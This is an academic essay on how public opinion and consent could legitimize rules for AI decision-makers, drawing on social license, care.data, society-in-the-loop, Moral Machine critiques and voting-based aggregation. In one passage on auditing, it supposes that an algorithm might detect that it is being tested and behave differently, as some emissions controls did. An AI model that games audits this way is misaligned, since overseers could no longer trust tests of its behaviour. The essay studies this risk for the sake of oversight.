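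Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab measures that more directly. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey participants before and after they discuss an issue, and can compare the changes with those in a control group that did not take part. For the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The lab described some of the changes of opinion at an earlier forum about AI as substantial (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024).

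A change of opinion shows that people's first answers were not their considered ones. Whether the later answers are better depends on what changed them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups tended to move towards positions that participants had supported aloud, especially when the speakers justified them well. The novelty of the arguments did not affect this tendency. These results are mildly encouraging, because people who merely followed the majority would not care how well it argued. But people can argue well for a false conclusion, and a group that hears only one side argued well will move towards that side.

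Organizers can also bias an assembly through the question they set. In November 2025 Meta and other companies joined the Stanford lab in consulting 503 people in India and the United States. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant could answer the first question by saying that an agent should never decide certain things, but both questions presuppose that people will use agents.

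### Which questions suit which judge

Experts are better judges than the public of anything they can check, including how many deaths a rule will cause, whether two standards of fairness are compatible, and whether an argument contradicts itself. If the public rejects a sentencing program because it wants two kinds of fairness that provably cannot be combined, designers should explain the conflict and ask again.

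People who live under a rule are often better than specialists at noticing what it does to them. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that a layperson can easily question the kidney programs' cutoffs. One program gave a five-year-old more points than a six-year-old, but gave a six-year-old no more than a 17-year-old. Specialists wrote that rule, and a parent would probably have questioned it at once. This kind of knowledge doesn't have to be widely shared, since one person who notices the problem is enough.

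A harder question is how much weight to give childhood compared with years on a waiting list. If experts who know the facts and arguments still disagree, nobody has shown that any of them is more accurate than a well-informed citizen. A varied group of citizens who have heard the experts seems the better judge. Its members are less likely than a small panel to share one school's mistakes, and nobody excluded from a panel would have Estlund's complaint. The case for citizens is weaker when most of the group would gain from the same answer. If they are deciding whether immigrants should go to the bottom of the list, self-interest and prejudice may mislead most of them together, and a larger assembly would then be more likely to choose the wrong answer. Experts or judges with nothing to gain are more likely to decide correctly.

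Neither the public nor philosophers are good judges of who should die in a particular crash, because philosophers' answers to such dilemmas are about as unstable as other people's.

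## Social license: permission from the people affected

A homeowner can refuse to sell her house to a developer, even one with much better ideas for the land. Her refusal counts because the house is hers, whether or not she is a good judge of town planning. Some writers think communities have a similar power, which they use when they give or withdraw a social license for an activity that affects them. If these writers are right, a community could refuse an AI decision-maker without first showing that its rules are mistaken.

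### From mining to other industries

The term "social license" is usually credited to James Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. In 1996 a dam failed at one of its mines in the Philippines, and toxic mud buried a village. In March 1997, Cooney told a World Bank conference that mining companies in developing countries needed a "social licence to operate" as well as government permits. *The Social Licence to Operate* (Breakey 2023) explains that Cooney was describing a business risk, because angry communities could disrupt a mine or make it very expensive to run. *Do politicians need a social licence* (RSA 2014) cites an industry survey in which losing local approval could cost a company up to $20 million a week.

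Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, shows that Cooney did not invent the term. Other writers credit Henson Moore, who used it in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996, but a doctoral thesis on education had used it by May of that year and a Shell director used it in a speech in June, both as if it were already familiar. Vanclay thinks the idea probably spread from an inquiry into the future of British companies that the RSA, a London society founded to encourage the arts and commerce, ran from 1993 to 1995. Its final report used "licence to operate" 14 times, without the word "social". The inquiry's director told Vanclay that he seemed to have heard the idea from a former BP executive, who said it was common in the extractive industries. The idea may therefore have come from those industries, as the usual story has it, but not from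 Cooney.

The mining consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier later turned the idea into a scale. At the lowest level, the community withholds or withdraws the license. It accepts a project once it considers the project legitimate, which requires the company to respect local laws and customs. It approves once it also finds the company credible, for instance because the company makes and keeps formal agreements. At the highest level, residents trust the company so much that they regard the project as partly their own. Residents who accept a mine may still prefer not to have it. Vanclay thinks nobody should try to measure social license, because it is only a metaphor.

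### Approval as a fact and as a source of rights

A company's "social license" can mean that the people affected approve of what it does, or that their approval gives it a right to go ahead that it would otherwise lack. Cooney meant something close to the first, factual claim. Breakey observes that people have since come to treat the license as something like a moral requirement.

The argument that even a lawful activity needs this permission runs roughly as follows:

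1. A law can authorize an activity without the agreement of the people it affects.
2. Some activities put people at risk, or use something that belongs to them, in a way that wrongs them unless they agree.
3. An activity of this kind therefore wrongs people who have not agreed to it, even if it is lawful.

A critic can reply that people in a democracy have already agreed through the representatives they elected, which the RSA describes as the classic social contract answer to whether governments need a social license. Breakey counters that companies sometimes capture their regulators and can afford more lawyers than their neighbours can. When that happens, he thinks, a loss of social license obliges a government at least to review the industry's standards and conduct. This gives the community a right to a hearing, but the government could still let the activity continue.

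Treating approval as decisive would also be unfair to some companies. Breakey points out that investors need stable laws, and that public feeling can be uninformed, selfish or easily swayed by a noisy minority. A company that spent ten years meeting every legal requirement could reasonably complain if a month of bad publicity cancelled its right to operate.

Dare (2023), in *The Normativity of Social Licence*, argues that both advocates and critics have underestimated how hard it is to show that approval creates a right. Comparing social license to ordinary licenses, as people often do, doesn't show this. A driving license gives its holder a right because the law authorizes the issuing agency to decide who may drive. A town's approval of a mine would work the same way only if the town already had authority over the mine, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Defining social license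 as morally binding approval doesn't help either, because a survey could then show that people approved but not that the company had a license. Dare concludes that a community's approval may be one factor to consider but does not settle whether a practice ought to go ahead.

Contractarians have tried to supply the missing step by arguing that power over people is legitimate if they have agreed to it, or would agree under the right conditions. One tradition, going back to Thomas Hobbes, treats the agreement as a bargain that each side accepts because it expects to gain. On this view a town's actual approval matters, but a poor town may approve a dangerous mine because there is no other work. Immanuel Kant asked instead whether people *could* agree to a law, and said that the contract need not be a historical event. His test gives the poor town some protection, but it treats the town's vote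 only as evidence of what its people could reasonably accept, so a project might pass the test even if they voted against it.

A Kantian can still insist that companies ask the people affected. A manager who tries to imagine what residents could accept will probably conclude that they could accept his plan, and asking them is the best way to check. This supports a duty to consult people and take their answers seriously, but not a duty to obey them.

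### Who gives the license

*Can I see your social license please?* argues that the term should be retired, partly because it has no agreed definition. This is also a practical problem, because nobody can tell whether a company has permission without knowing who was entitled to give it. In 1996 Jerry Ellis, the deputy chairman of the Australian mining company BHP, said that any company needed a "social licence", and admitted that BHP had made a mistake over the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea. BHP had dealt with most of the communities along the river but had not listened carefully enough to the group who lived where the sediment was worst.

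Breakey distinguishes communities of place, such as people who drink from a river near a mine, from communities of interest, such as an international environmental group. Both may care about the mine, but permission has to come mainly from people who could be wronged by it. The environmental group can point out a danger or speak for residents who ask it to, but its approval can't replace the residents' approval.

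The people affected may disagree even when it is clear whom to ask. Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 adults vote for a mine and 300 vote against it. If the supporters live on a hill and the opponents live along the river, the people who bear little of the risk are willing to impose it on the people who bear most of it. Taebi points out that giving each opponent a veto would go too far. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) proposes a middle position, in which a license doesn't require unanimity, but people who disagree with the outcome should be able to recognize that the result and the process are defensible and reflect common values. This standard is demanding, because the 700 would have to show the 300 more than the vote count.

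Refusal is easier to recognize than permission. Vanclay says obvious protest shows that a company has no license, but that the absence of protest doesn't show that it has one. People may be afraid to protest, or may not have heard about the project. Even protest is ambiguous in a divided town, where the protesters may be a small minority. A sensible official would treat a protest as a reason to find out what the other residents think.

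Companies can also manufacture consent. Breakey describes firms that hold one public meeting, mention a certificate and declare that they have a social license. As early as November 1996, a columnist in *Investors Chronicle* noted that United Utilities, a British firm that boasted of its commitment to the RSA's principles, was constantly in public trouble and had an unusually long list of public relations advisers. Carter and colleagues distinguish real dialogue from attempts to "capture" the public, meaning to persuade people to accept what experts have already decided. One test of genuine approval is whether people would still approve if they learned what the company had left out. The Louisiana towns that offered sites for a "chemical facility", for example, had not approved a uranium plant. Another test is whether the company would have changed or dropped its plan if people had said no.

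### care.data

England's care.data program collapsed even though it was lawful. It was meant to collect records every month from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors of the National Health Service (NHS), and link them with hospital records for planning and research. It was not an AI decision-maker, because it decided nothing about any individual's treatment, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a lawful system that failed to get permission from the people affected.

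The Health and Social Care Act 2012 empowered a public body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, to take identifiable information from GPs' records. GPs had to hand it over unless the patient opted out. In January 2014 the NHS sent households a leaflet that explained the benefits of sharing information but not the risks, and contained no opt-out form. Ford, Kazempour and colleagues (2020), in *Media content analysis of general practitioners' reactions to care.data*, cite a survey of 1,400 people in which only 23% remembered receiving the leaflet and 45% did not understand the care.data scheme. In another survey, 80% of 600 GPs felt they did not know enough about it.

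According to Pulse's *Government scraps flagship GP record-sharing project care.data*, the NHS suspended care.data on 18 February 2014, days before it was due to start. Pilots followed, but the government closed the program in 2016 after a review by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian. The NHS statement *Review of health and care data security and consent* explained that the consent model Caldicott proposed went further than the one planned for care.data.

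Carter and colleagues think that care.data lacked a social license for three reasons. The NHS gave patients too little reason to trust the process. The scheme disturbed the long-standing expectation that what patients tell their GP stays private. It was also unclear whether the scheme served the public good, since its aims included economic growth and patients feared that companies would profit from their records.

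They call the scheme "perfectly lawful", but many GPs were less sure. Ford and colleagues explain that a doctor may share confidential information only if the patient would expect it. GPs were required by statute to send the records, but doing so might breach their duty of confidentiality, since many patients had no idea what was happening. Some GPs opted out all their patients, which broke their contracts with the NHS. So whether the scheme was lawful, as well as whether it was acceptable, probably depended partly on patients' understanding.

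Care.data is strong evidence that a scheme can fail for lack of approval even when Parliament has authorized it. It is weaker evidence that refusal binds regardless of people's reasons, because many of the objections were good. *Care.data and access to UK health records* found that the program protected anonymity poorly, had an unsuitable opt-out system and was unclear about who could use the data. A better test would be a version with these faults corrected. Patients would still have had a claim to keep their own records out, because they had disclosed the information in confidence. Like the homeowner, they would have had a basis for refusing that Dare's objection does not address. But that claim would not have entitled them to stop other patients from sharing their own records.

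A successor scheme in 2021 came close to testing this. The government announced that it would treat patients as consenting unless they opted out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June, which raised the share of patients opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. The government then paused the scheme to consult people, according to *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*. The other 95% or so of patients did not necessarily approve, since many may never have heard of the scheme. The government had no good evidence of what most patients thought, which was a better reason to pause than the number of opt-outs.

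Individual refusals can also harm other people, even when each person is entitled to refuse. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of ten million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. If 5% of them opted out at random, the chance would fall only to 78%. But if people with anxiety and people with the cancer were both unusually likely to opt out, the data could show a false link between the two conditions, and doctors might needlessly alarm patients with anxiety.

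An opt-out also means little if the institution ignores it. The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared* reports that about 700,000 patients registered one type of opt-out, which should have applied immediately, but the Information Centre disregarded it until April 2016.

### "Social permission" for AI

AI companies now use similar language. In 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the industry had to do "the hard work in earning the social permission". According to Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*, he said AI companies could not expect support if they announced that white-collar jobs were gone, that the technology might be a weapon and that they would use all the power for data centers. He also doubted that the public would tolerate a few companies "doing all of the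 learning for the world".

*Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, a World Economic Forum article by Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes from March 2026, is mostly about electricity, water and local jobs. They report that opposition in the United States blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of data center projects in 2025, and they recommend involving communities early and giving them visible benefits, such as heat from the data centers for local homes. They call public legitimacy a "competitive business advantage", which is Cooney's original idea applied to a new industry. The article treats public opinion as an obstacle and does not imply that a company would wrong people by building a data center without their approval.

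Social license fits data centers well because their neighbours can refuse a site, and a company can compensate them for noise or higher bills. It fits a system's moral rules less well. A kidney-allocation program, for example, affects patients all over a country, most of whom have never seen its rules. Compensation would often be inappropriate too. If the program put immigrants at the bottom of the list, a hospital couldn't make that acceptable by offering the town a new clinic in return for its approval.

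People also can't opt out individually, as patients could with their records. A pedestrian who objects to how self-driving cars choose between victims can't have every car make an exception for her. Any refusal would have to be collective, and every rule for allocating kidneys or risk disadvantages somebody. If a rule needed permission from everyone it disadvantaged, no rule would pass, including the one doctors follow now. Breakey notes that new industries face more trouble over social license than established ones, which people accept partly because they are used to them. For the same reason, people would probably demand permission for the new program but not for the old rule, even if the old rule was worse and nobody had ever approved it.

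Permission makes more sense for the decision to use a machine at all. Patients can coherently refuse to let a program allocate kidneys, because doctors could do it instead, but they can't refuse every rule, because even a lottery is one. Their case for refusing would be strongest where they had entrusted something to a human on the understanding that a human would decide, as patients had entrusted their secrets to their GPs.

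Umair Ghori and Tarisa Yasin apply social license to the decision whether to develop weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. According to Breakey, who edited the volume containing their chapter, they argue that lawmakers can interpret what the public will license and legislate accordingly. Where lawmakers don't, campaign groups can set out which weapons have a license and press for laws. This could give citizens a useful say over what their own governments build. But the people with the most at stake are those the weapons might kill, many of them in other countries, and those citizens' license isn't permission from them.

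## Society-in-the-loop and the algorithmic social contract

Nobody can get permission for a self-driving car's crash rule from every pedestrian it might harm. Governments have the same problem with laws. Social contract theorists answer it by tracing the state's right to rule to an agreement among its citizens, and *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) proposes a similar agreement for algorithms. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, also helped create the Moral Machine website. Some objections to the website are really objections to his proposal, and others concern only the website.

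### From one overseer to a whole society

Engineers say an automated process has a *human in the loop* (HITL) when a person supervises it and can intervene, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Rahwan says this person can catch mistakes. If a credit-scoring program rejects an adult because somebody mistyped her age, an employee may see from her photograph that she isn't a child. The person can also be held accountable when something goes wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful. The accountable person need not be watching at the time. Programmers who developed a self-driving car can be held accountable for a crash long afterwards.

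This arrangement works when everyone wants the same thing from the system. The pilot and her passengers all want the plane to land safely, so she can recognize a malfunction. Rahwan contrasts this with a program that controls millions of cars, or one that filters the news for millions of citizens. Suppose an overseer notices that the cars pass closer to cyclists than to trucks. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much a cyclist's safety should count against a passenger's. She can't answer that question from her engineering training, and nobody has authorized her to decide it for the cyclists.

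Rahwan calls his alternative *society-in-the-loop* (SITL) and sums it up in a formula:

SITL = HITL + Social Contract

Through the contract, society has to settle two questions that an individual overseer can't. The first is how to trade values off against one another, for example how much privacy to give up for security, or which notion of fairness a program should follow when it can't satisfy them all. The second is who benefits and who bears the burdens. If driverless cars make roads safer, somebody has to decide how to divide the added safety between passengers and pedestrians.

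Rahwan wants the public to have control over algorithms similar to its control over government. Citizens leave the details of government to officials, but they judge the results and can replace the people in charge. He doesn't expect the public to supervise individual decisions, and he expects its control over algorithms to work at the pace of legislation.

### Three gaps

Rahwan sees three obstacles. The first is that people who are good at spotting moral problems, such as lawyers and philosophers, often can't state their demands in a form engineers can use. A programmer can't apply "Don't endanger cyclists unfairly" without a measurable definition of "unfairly." One definition would be raising any cyclist's risk per mile above what it was with human drivers, but there are others, and choosing among them is a moral decision.

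A clear rule may also require something a car can't do. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, in a 2025 book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, write that "Regulation needs to talk to code". Hölzer's review *Enter Technico* (2025) criticizes the book for lacking an engineer's perspective and argues that cars in crash scenarios should brake by default and not take evasive action. A car that always brakes in its own lane doesn't choose between victims, so its programmers would have no use for most of the public's preferences about whom to spare.

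Another gap is that the burdens an algorithm imposes on third parties are hard to measure. Rahwan compares the problem to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent accidents but also make driving impossible, so regulators look for a balance that society is comfortable with and adjust it as they learn. A self-driving car involves many more trade-offs than a speed limit, including how much room to leave each time it overtakes. If its software learns from experience, the balance may also shift after regulators have approved it.

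The remaining problem is how to check that algorithms comply. Publishing a program's source code helps little, because discrimination often comes from the combination of code and data. Rahwan would judge algorithms by their behavior, as we judge people. An auditor could send a hiring program fake job applications, or run a self-driving car through simulated traffic to see whether it shifts risk onto cyclists. But a program might detect the test. Some cars' emissions controls worked in official tests but switched off on the road, and a self-driving car might infer from an unusual number of dilemmas that it was in a simulation. Rahwan therefore wants auditors to monitor algorithms in real use as well, partly with other programs.

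Auditing would be worthwhile even if no algorithmic social contract existed. A regulator can check whether a car endangers cyclists more than its maker claims without knowing the source of its own authority. The contract is supposed to explain why the standard the regulator enforces is binding on people who dislike it.

### What kind of agreement?

An actual agreement would best explain why an algorithmic social contract would bind people, but nobody has made one. Someone who answers the Moral Machine's dilemmas reports her preferences but doesn't promise to accept the result if other visitors outvote her. An election comes closer, since voters usually expect to live with the outcome, but how cars should distribute risk rarely decides an election.

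Rahwan says that parts of the social contract are implicit in the norms of everyday life, which suggests tacit agreement. John Locke thought that even travelling on a country's highways amounted to tacit consent to its government. By that standard, anyone who walks down a street where self-driving cars operate has accepted the rules that govern them. David Hume objected to arguments from tacit consent by comparing them to the claim that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he would drown if he left. His objection also applies to a pedestrian who has to cross a road to get to work, and who has not much more freedom to refuse.

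The agreement could also be hypothetical, meaning one that people would make under suitable conditions. Rahwan discusses a proposal of this kind, based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. A hypothetical agreement can show that a rule is fair, but it is not a substitute for permission, just as a homeowner who would have accepted a good offer for her house has not sold it. A hypothetical contract therefore gets its force from whatever reasons would have led people to agree, and those reasons must themselves be defended.

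It is also unclear who the parties to the contract are. Rahwan writes of "society as a whole", but *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* argues that society has no single aggregate view on ethics. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision can change the answer. Views may also differ between countries. Awad and colleagues suggest, based on the Moral Machine data, that people in the Netherlands and Singapore might readily accept cars that favour law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers, while the same rule might anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Another of Rahwan's examples is how much collateral damage to accept in autonomous warfare. As with a social license for such weapons, most of the people harmed would be outside the agreement.

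People who disagree with the ethics built into a machine have few options. A buyer can decline to use it, as Bonnefon and colleagues note, but a pedestrian can only campaign and vote. Rahwan means the contract to cover powerful algorithms whether or not a government operates them, and voters can't dismiss the head of a car company, so they need a regulator with power over the company. Rahwan does call for regulation and industry standards, but then ordinary law and elections protect dissenters, and both existed before the algorithmic contract.

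### Hobbes's contract and Rawls's

The answers change with the version of the contract. In Rahwan's account of Thomas Hobbes, government is legitimate because it lets people cooperate by enforcing agreements among strangers. This fits the problem Bonnefon and colleagues found with self-driving cars. Suppose that each person's yearly risk of dying on the road, in deaths per 100,000 people, depends on her own car and everyone else's as follows:

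| | Everyone else's car minimizes deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimizes deaths | 4 | 7 |
| Her car protects its passengers | 3 | 6 |

Each buyer is safer in a car that protects her, whatever other people buy. Everyone reasons the same way, so everyone faces a risk of 6 instead of 4. A government that requires all cars to minimize deaths makes everyone safer. On Hobbes's view, people have reason to accept the government's authority because of that benefit, even if they dislike the rule.

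This argument works only if everyone gains, though. If a rule saved passengers by exposing cyclists to more danger, cyclists would not have this reason to accept it. Hobbes's subjects also make their covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, so the sovereign can't break it, and a dissenting minority must accept whomever the majority chose. Rahwan, by contrast, writes that we spent centuries taming Hobbes's Leviathan and must now tame a "Techno-Leviathan", and his call to monitor and correct algorithms doesn't fit a contract that the ruler can't violate.

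Hobbes held that nobody can sign away the right to defend their own life. Applied to cars, this view oddly implies that the state may order every car to steer into a barrier when that saves more people, yet a passenger who grabs the wheel to stop it does nothing wrong.

Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. According to Rahwan, Derek Leben has turned this into an algorithm for cars. The people choosing don't know whether they will be passengers or pedestrians in a crash. Leben thinks they would choose by *maximin*, picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

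Suppose a car can stay on course, exposing ten pedestrians to a 30% risk of death each, or swerve, exposing its one passenger to a 90% risk. Staying on course would kill three people on average, while swerving would kill 0.9, so a car that minimizes expected deaths will swerve. A maximin rule would keep it on course, because the worst-off person would then face a 30% risk rather than a 90% risk. If death is certain either way, as in the Moral Machine, the worst outcome is the same for one victim as for ten, and maximin alone doesn't favour either option.

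People behind the veil need not choose by maximin. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who didn't know their position should treat every position as equally likely. In this crash, they would have about a 27% chance of dying if the car stayed on course and an 8% chance if it swerved, so they would choose to swerve. Leben's algorithm, which also starts from the veil, would keep the car on course.

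Rawls designed his theory for the basic institutions of a society, so it may be better suited to choosing a rule for all cars than to deciding what to do in a single crash. Awad and colleagues imagined two programs, one that kills 15 passengers and five cyclists and another that kills one passenger and 19 cyclists. If there are 900,000 passengers and 100,000 cyclists, cyclists are the worst-off group under both. Their risk of death is five in 100,000 under the first program and 19 in 100,000 under the second, so maximin favours the first. Harsanyi's chooser would be indifferent, since each program kills 20 people in a million.

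Hobbes's and Rawls's versions of the social contract both give surveys of public opinion little weight. For Hobbes, public opinion matters mainly when it threatens the peace. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, nobody knows whether she is an executive or homeless, so a preference for saving executives has no influence. Rahwan gives actual opinion a larger role. He accepts the journalist Walter Lippmann's point that the public can't master every policy question, but argues that experts alone can't dictate a society's values, and that these values must influence how we judge experts and algorithms.

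### The quarrel over the Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues describe the Moral Machine as a tool for the public-engagement part of society-in-the-loop, so it shows what using actual public opinion might involve. Its critics objected to it for very different reasons.

John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), accuses the Moral Machine experimenters of making reckless assumptions about the nature of morality and law, and about what current vehicles can do. In his view, they find out what the public prefers and then claim that the public accepts cars that follow those preferences. Dumouchel, in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* (2019), similarly calls the experiment a market survey about the social acceptance of a dangerous technology and says it has very little to do with ethics.

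A larger or more representative sample wouldn't answer Harris's objection. Even if four million visitors approve of a car that kills a homeless man to save an executive, they have not given permission on the homeless man's behalf. The objection therefore applies to Rahwan's proposal, at least if measured opinion is supposed to give the contract its authority. It is weaker against a rule that a legislature adopts after public debate and that courts can strike down, because that rule's authority comes from the procedure.

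Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that the website asks the wrong question, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A visitor who has to choose between a baby and an old woman may save the baby. But if every car followed that rule, she writes, children could run around a supermarket parking lot in safety while cars swerved into the elderly, who would lose access to public places. Likewise, if cars always swerved onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the street, it would be sensible to walk in the street.

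The parking lot example is exaggerated, since a car has to choose only when it can't stop, and cars in parking lots are usually slow. But Jaques is right that a rule has effects that can't be seen in any single crash. Thinking about rules also brings up options the website left out, such as guardrails, better crosswalks and clearer sightlines. She suggests that the fair rule for the remaining cases may involve chance.

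She is less convincing when she says that a rule against sparing jaywalkers amounts to a death penalty for a trivial offence. The authorities could choose not to impose a penalty, whereas a car that spares the jaywalker will kill somebody else. One could favour the other person because the jaywalker chose to take a risk, without thinking that he deserves to die.

Jaques's argument weakens the survey but supports Rahwan's proposal. Rahwan wants society to decide who gains and who loses, which depends on the pattern a rule creates, and isolated crashes hide that pattern. Researchers could instead ask people to choose between the two programs above. Awad and colleagues accept that their data don't solve this statistical version of the problem, but call them a useful starting point. That seems generous, since a person's choice between a baby and an old woman is poor evidence of what that person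 would think about excluding old people from parking lots.

In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) object that the website offers dilemmas in which saving the most lives seems right and leaves out those in which it doesn't, such as the footbridge case. In one of their examples, a car must hit either a vehicle whose passenger wears a seatbelt or one whose passenger doesn't. Minimizing deaths means hitting the person with the seatbelt, which seems unfair and rewards recklessness. In another, a bystander can save five strangers only by diverting a trolley onto her own four children, and most people think she may refuse. Furey and Hill conclude that the conflict between the cars people think moral and the cars they would buy isn't genuine, and that the project is largely responsible for it.

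The seatbelt case is a good one. The case of the children proves less, because even if a mother may favour her children, it doesn't follow that a company may sell her a car that does so at strangers' expense. The website can't have created the conflict, since Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys had found it before the site opened. Awad and colleagues also found no evidence that seeing such dilemmas made people more negative about self-driving cars, although they were testing the effects of their own kind of work. Furey and Hill say that the project doesn't control for the order of the dilemmas, but according to Awad and colleagues the site varied the order between sessions. A survey with a wider range of dilemmas would meet Furey and Hill's main objection, which doesn't affect Rahwan's proposal.

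The philosopher Hubert Etienne's objection goes furthest. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Etienne, 2020) warns against both the normative use of the experiment and the approach behind it. According to Rigley's (2022) summary, Etienne objects that an experiment meant to describe people's beliefs inspired systems that decide by what amounts to a public vote. He argues that the visitors were unusually interested in technology and reacted without reasoning, and that adding up uninformed beliefs doesn't produce shared knowledge. In his view, people reason and debate about ethics rather than settling it by counting votes. He has also described this use of voting methods as a great danger to democracies.

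Better sampling and time for discussion could answer the complaints about the visitors, but the point about voting is harder to answer. Rahwan takes the idea of a "general will" from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who distinguished it from the sum of people's private wills. A survey measures something closer to that sum. Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, also argue that societies should resolve moral disagreement through democratic participation rather than by aggregating preferences. Rahwan could accept this, because his proposal needs some way of negotiating values and the Moral Machine is only one possible method.

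Etienne also argues that automated ethical decisions break the chain of responsibility, because machines aren't moral agents. This threatens society-in-the-loop, because one of the two reasons for having a human in the loop was to provide somebody to blame, and adding society could remove that. If a car kills a cyclist by following a rule compiled from 40 million answers, the manufacturer can say that society chose the rule, and no visitor to the website will feel responsible. The remedy is for an identifiable official or agency to adopt the rule and answer for it. Etienne's solution, according to Rigley, is to leave ethical decisions to human drivers. But a driver in a crash has no time to deliberate, and Awad and colleagues reply that cars can be programmed to do what people would choose on reflection.

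### Informing without binding

The experimenters generally reply that their critics have misunderstood the aim. Before the results came out, Bonnefon told Libération (2017) that the team wanted to anticipate public outrage and measure its risks, not to press lawmakers to follow the opinions it recorded. Members of the team gave a fuller answer in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist. They say that experts should decide, and that nobody should turn visitors' preferences directly into policy or code. But they argue that experts still have to find out what the public cares about, and that the existing methods have flaws. Opinion polls often don't reveal people's reasons, and official consultations mostly attract people who already follow the subject.

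They add that experts sometimes need the public's help. The German ethics commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries and also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Each makes sense alone, but an engineer can't easily follow both. Public opinion could resolve the conflict or show that the question needs more debate.

Furey and Hill doubt that the aim was always so modest. They quote a 2017 paper in which members of the project built a voting system from the choices of 1.3 million visitors and said that the system could arguably make "credible decisions" in dilemmas about self-driving cars. The paper did more than start a conversation, though it demonstrated a method rather than recommending a policy.

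The modest position meets Harris's objection because it doesn't treat popularity as permission, and Etienne's objection about responsibility because the experts who decide can be held to account. But it doesn't amount to a contract. The pilot in the original loop can overrule the autopilot, whereas here the experts can overrule society. Parties to a contract can demand what it promises them, and merely informing a decision gives the public no such right. The public would have something closer to a party's rights if the law required experts to justify any departure from public preferences, as Awad and colleagues want them to, and let a court or legislature send back inadequately justified rules.

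## Turning public judgments into rules for a system

Officials who must justify departing from public preferences first need to know what the public would prefer in the case at hand. Surveys rarely settle that. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged about 14 crashes on average, and real cars will be in crashes that no visitor judged. Someone has to turn these limited answers into a rule that covers every case, and their method partly determines the rule.

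### A model of every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a general method and tried it on the Moral Machine data. It has four steps:

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen pairs each.
2. Use each voter's answers to build a model of how she would rank any set of outcomes, including ones she never saw.
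3. Combine the individual models into one that approximates everybody's preferences.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to work out how voters would rank the available outcomes, and pick one by a voting rule.

The third step saves time, because a car can't run a million models in an emergency. The fourth applies only if the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

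The data came from 1.3 million visitors, who had made 18.25 million comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many characters of each type it involved, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. For each voter, the software estimated a weight for each number. An outcome's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by their weights, and the probability that the voter will choose outcome *x* over outcome *z* is

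P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the model expects the voter to choose each outcome half the time. If *x* scores one point more, it expects her to choose *x* 84% of the time.

Fourteen answers are too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simulation with only ten features, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% when each made 100. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that the Moral Machine's data may not be enough for accurate models. They report that a later team predicted visitors' choices better by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. Under that assumption, however, the model of each voter depends partly on other people's answers.

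### Which choice is society's?

Suppose a car can brake in its lane (A), swerve left (B) or swerve right (C). Three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Under the *plurality* rule, the outcome with the most first-place votes wins. Under a *Borda count*, an outcome gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place.

| Outcome | First-place votes | Borda points |
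|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (3 × 2) + (2 × 0) = 6 |
| B | 2 | (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7 |
| C | 0 | (3 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 2 |

Plurality picks A and the Borda count picks B. A defender of plurality can say that most of the five voters prefer A, while a defender of the Borda count can say that two of them think A is the worst outcome and nobody thinks that of B. Both arguments are reasonable, so the group has no collective choice until somebody picks a rule.

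The Borda result also depends on an option that has no chance of winning. If a truck blocks the right-hand path, C is no longer possible, and each remaining outcome gets one point for every voter who prefers it. A then beats B by three points to two, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system avoids both problems. Once a single model of this kind represents all the voters, the highest-scoring outcome is a winner under plurality, the Borda count and the other common rules, and removing a losing option doesn't change a Borda winner. This is because, if A scores higher than B in such a model, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. The five voters break this pattern, so no single model of this kind could represent them exactly. Among them, A-B-C is more common than B-A-C, but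 B-C-A is more common than A-C-B.

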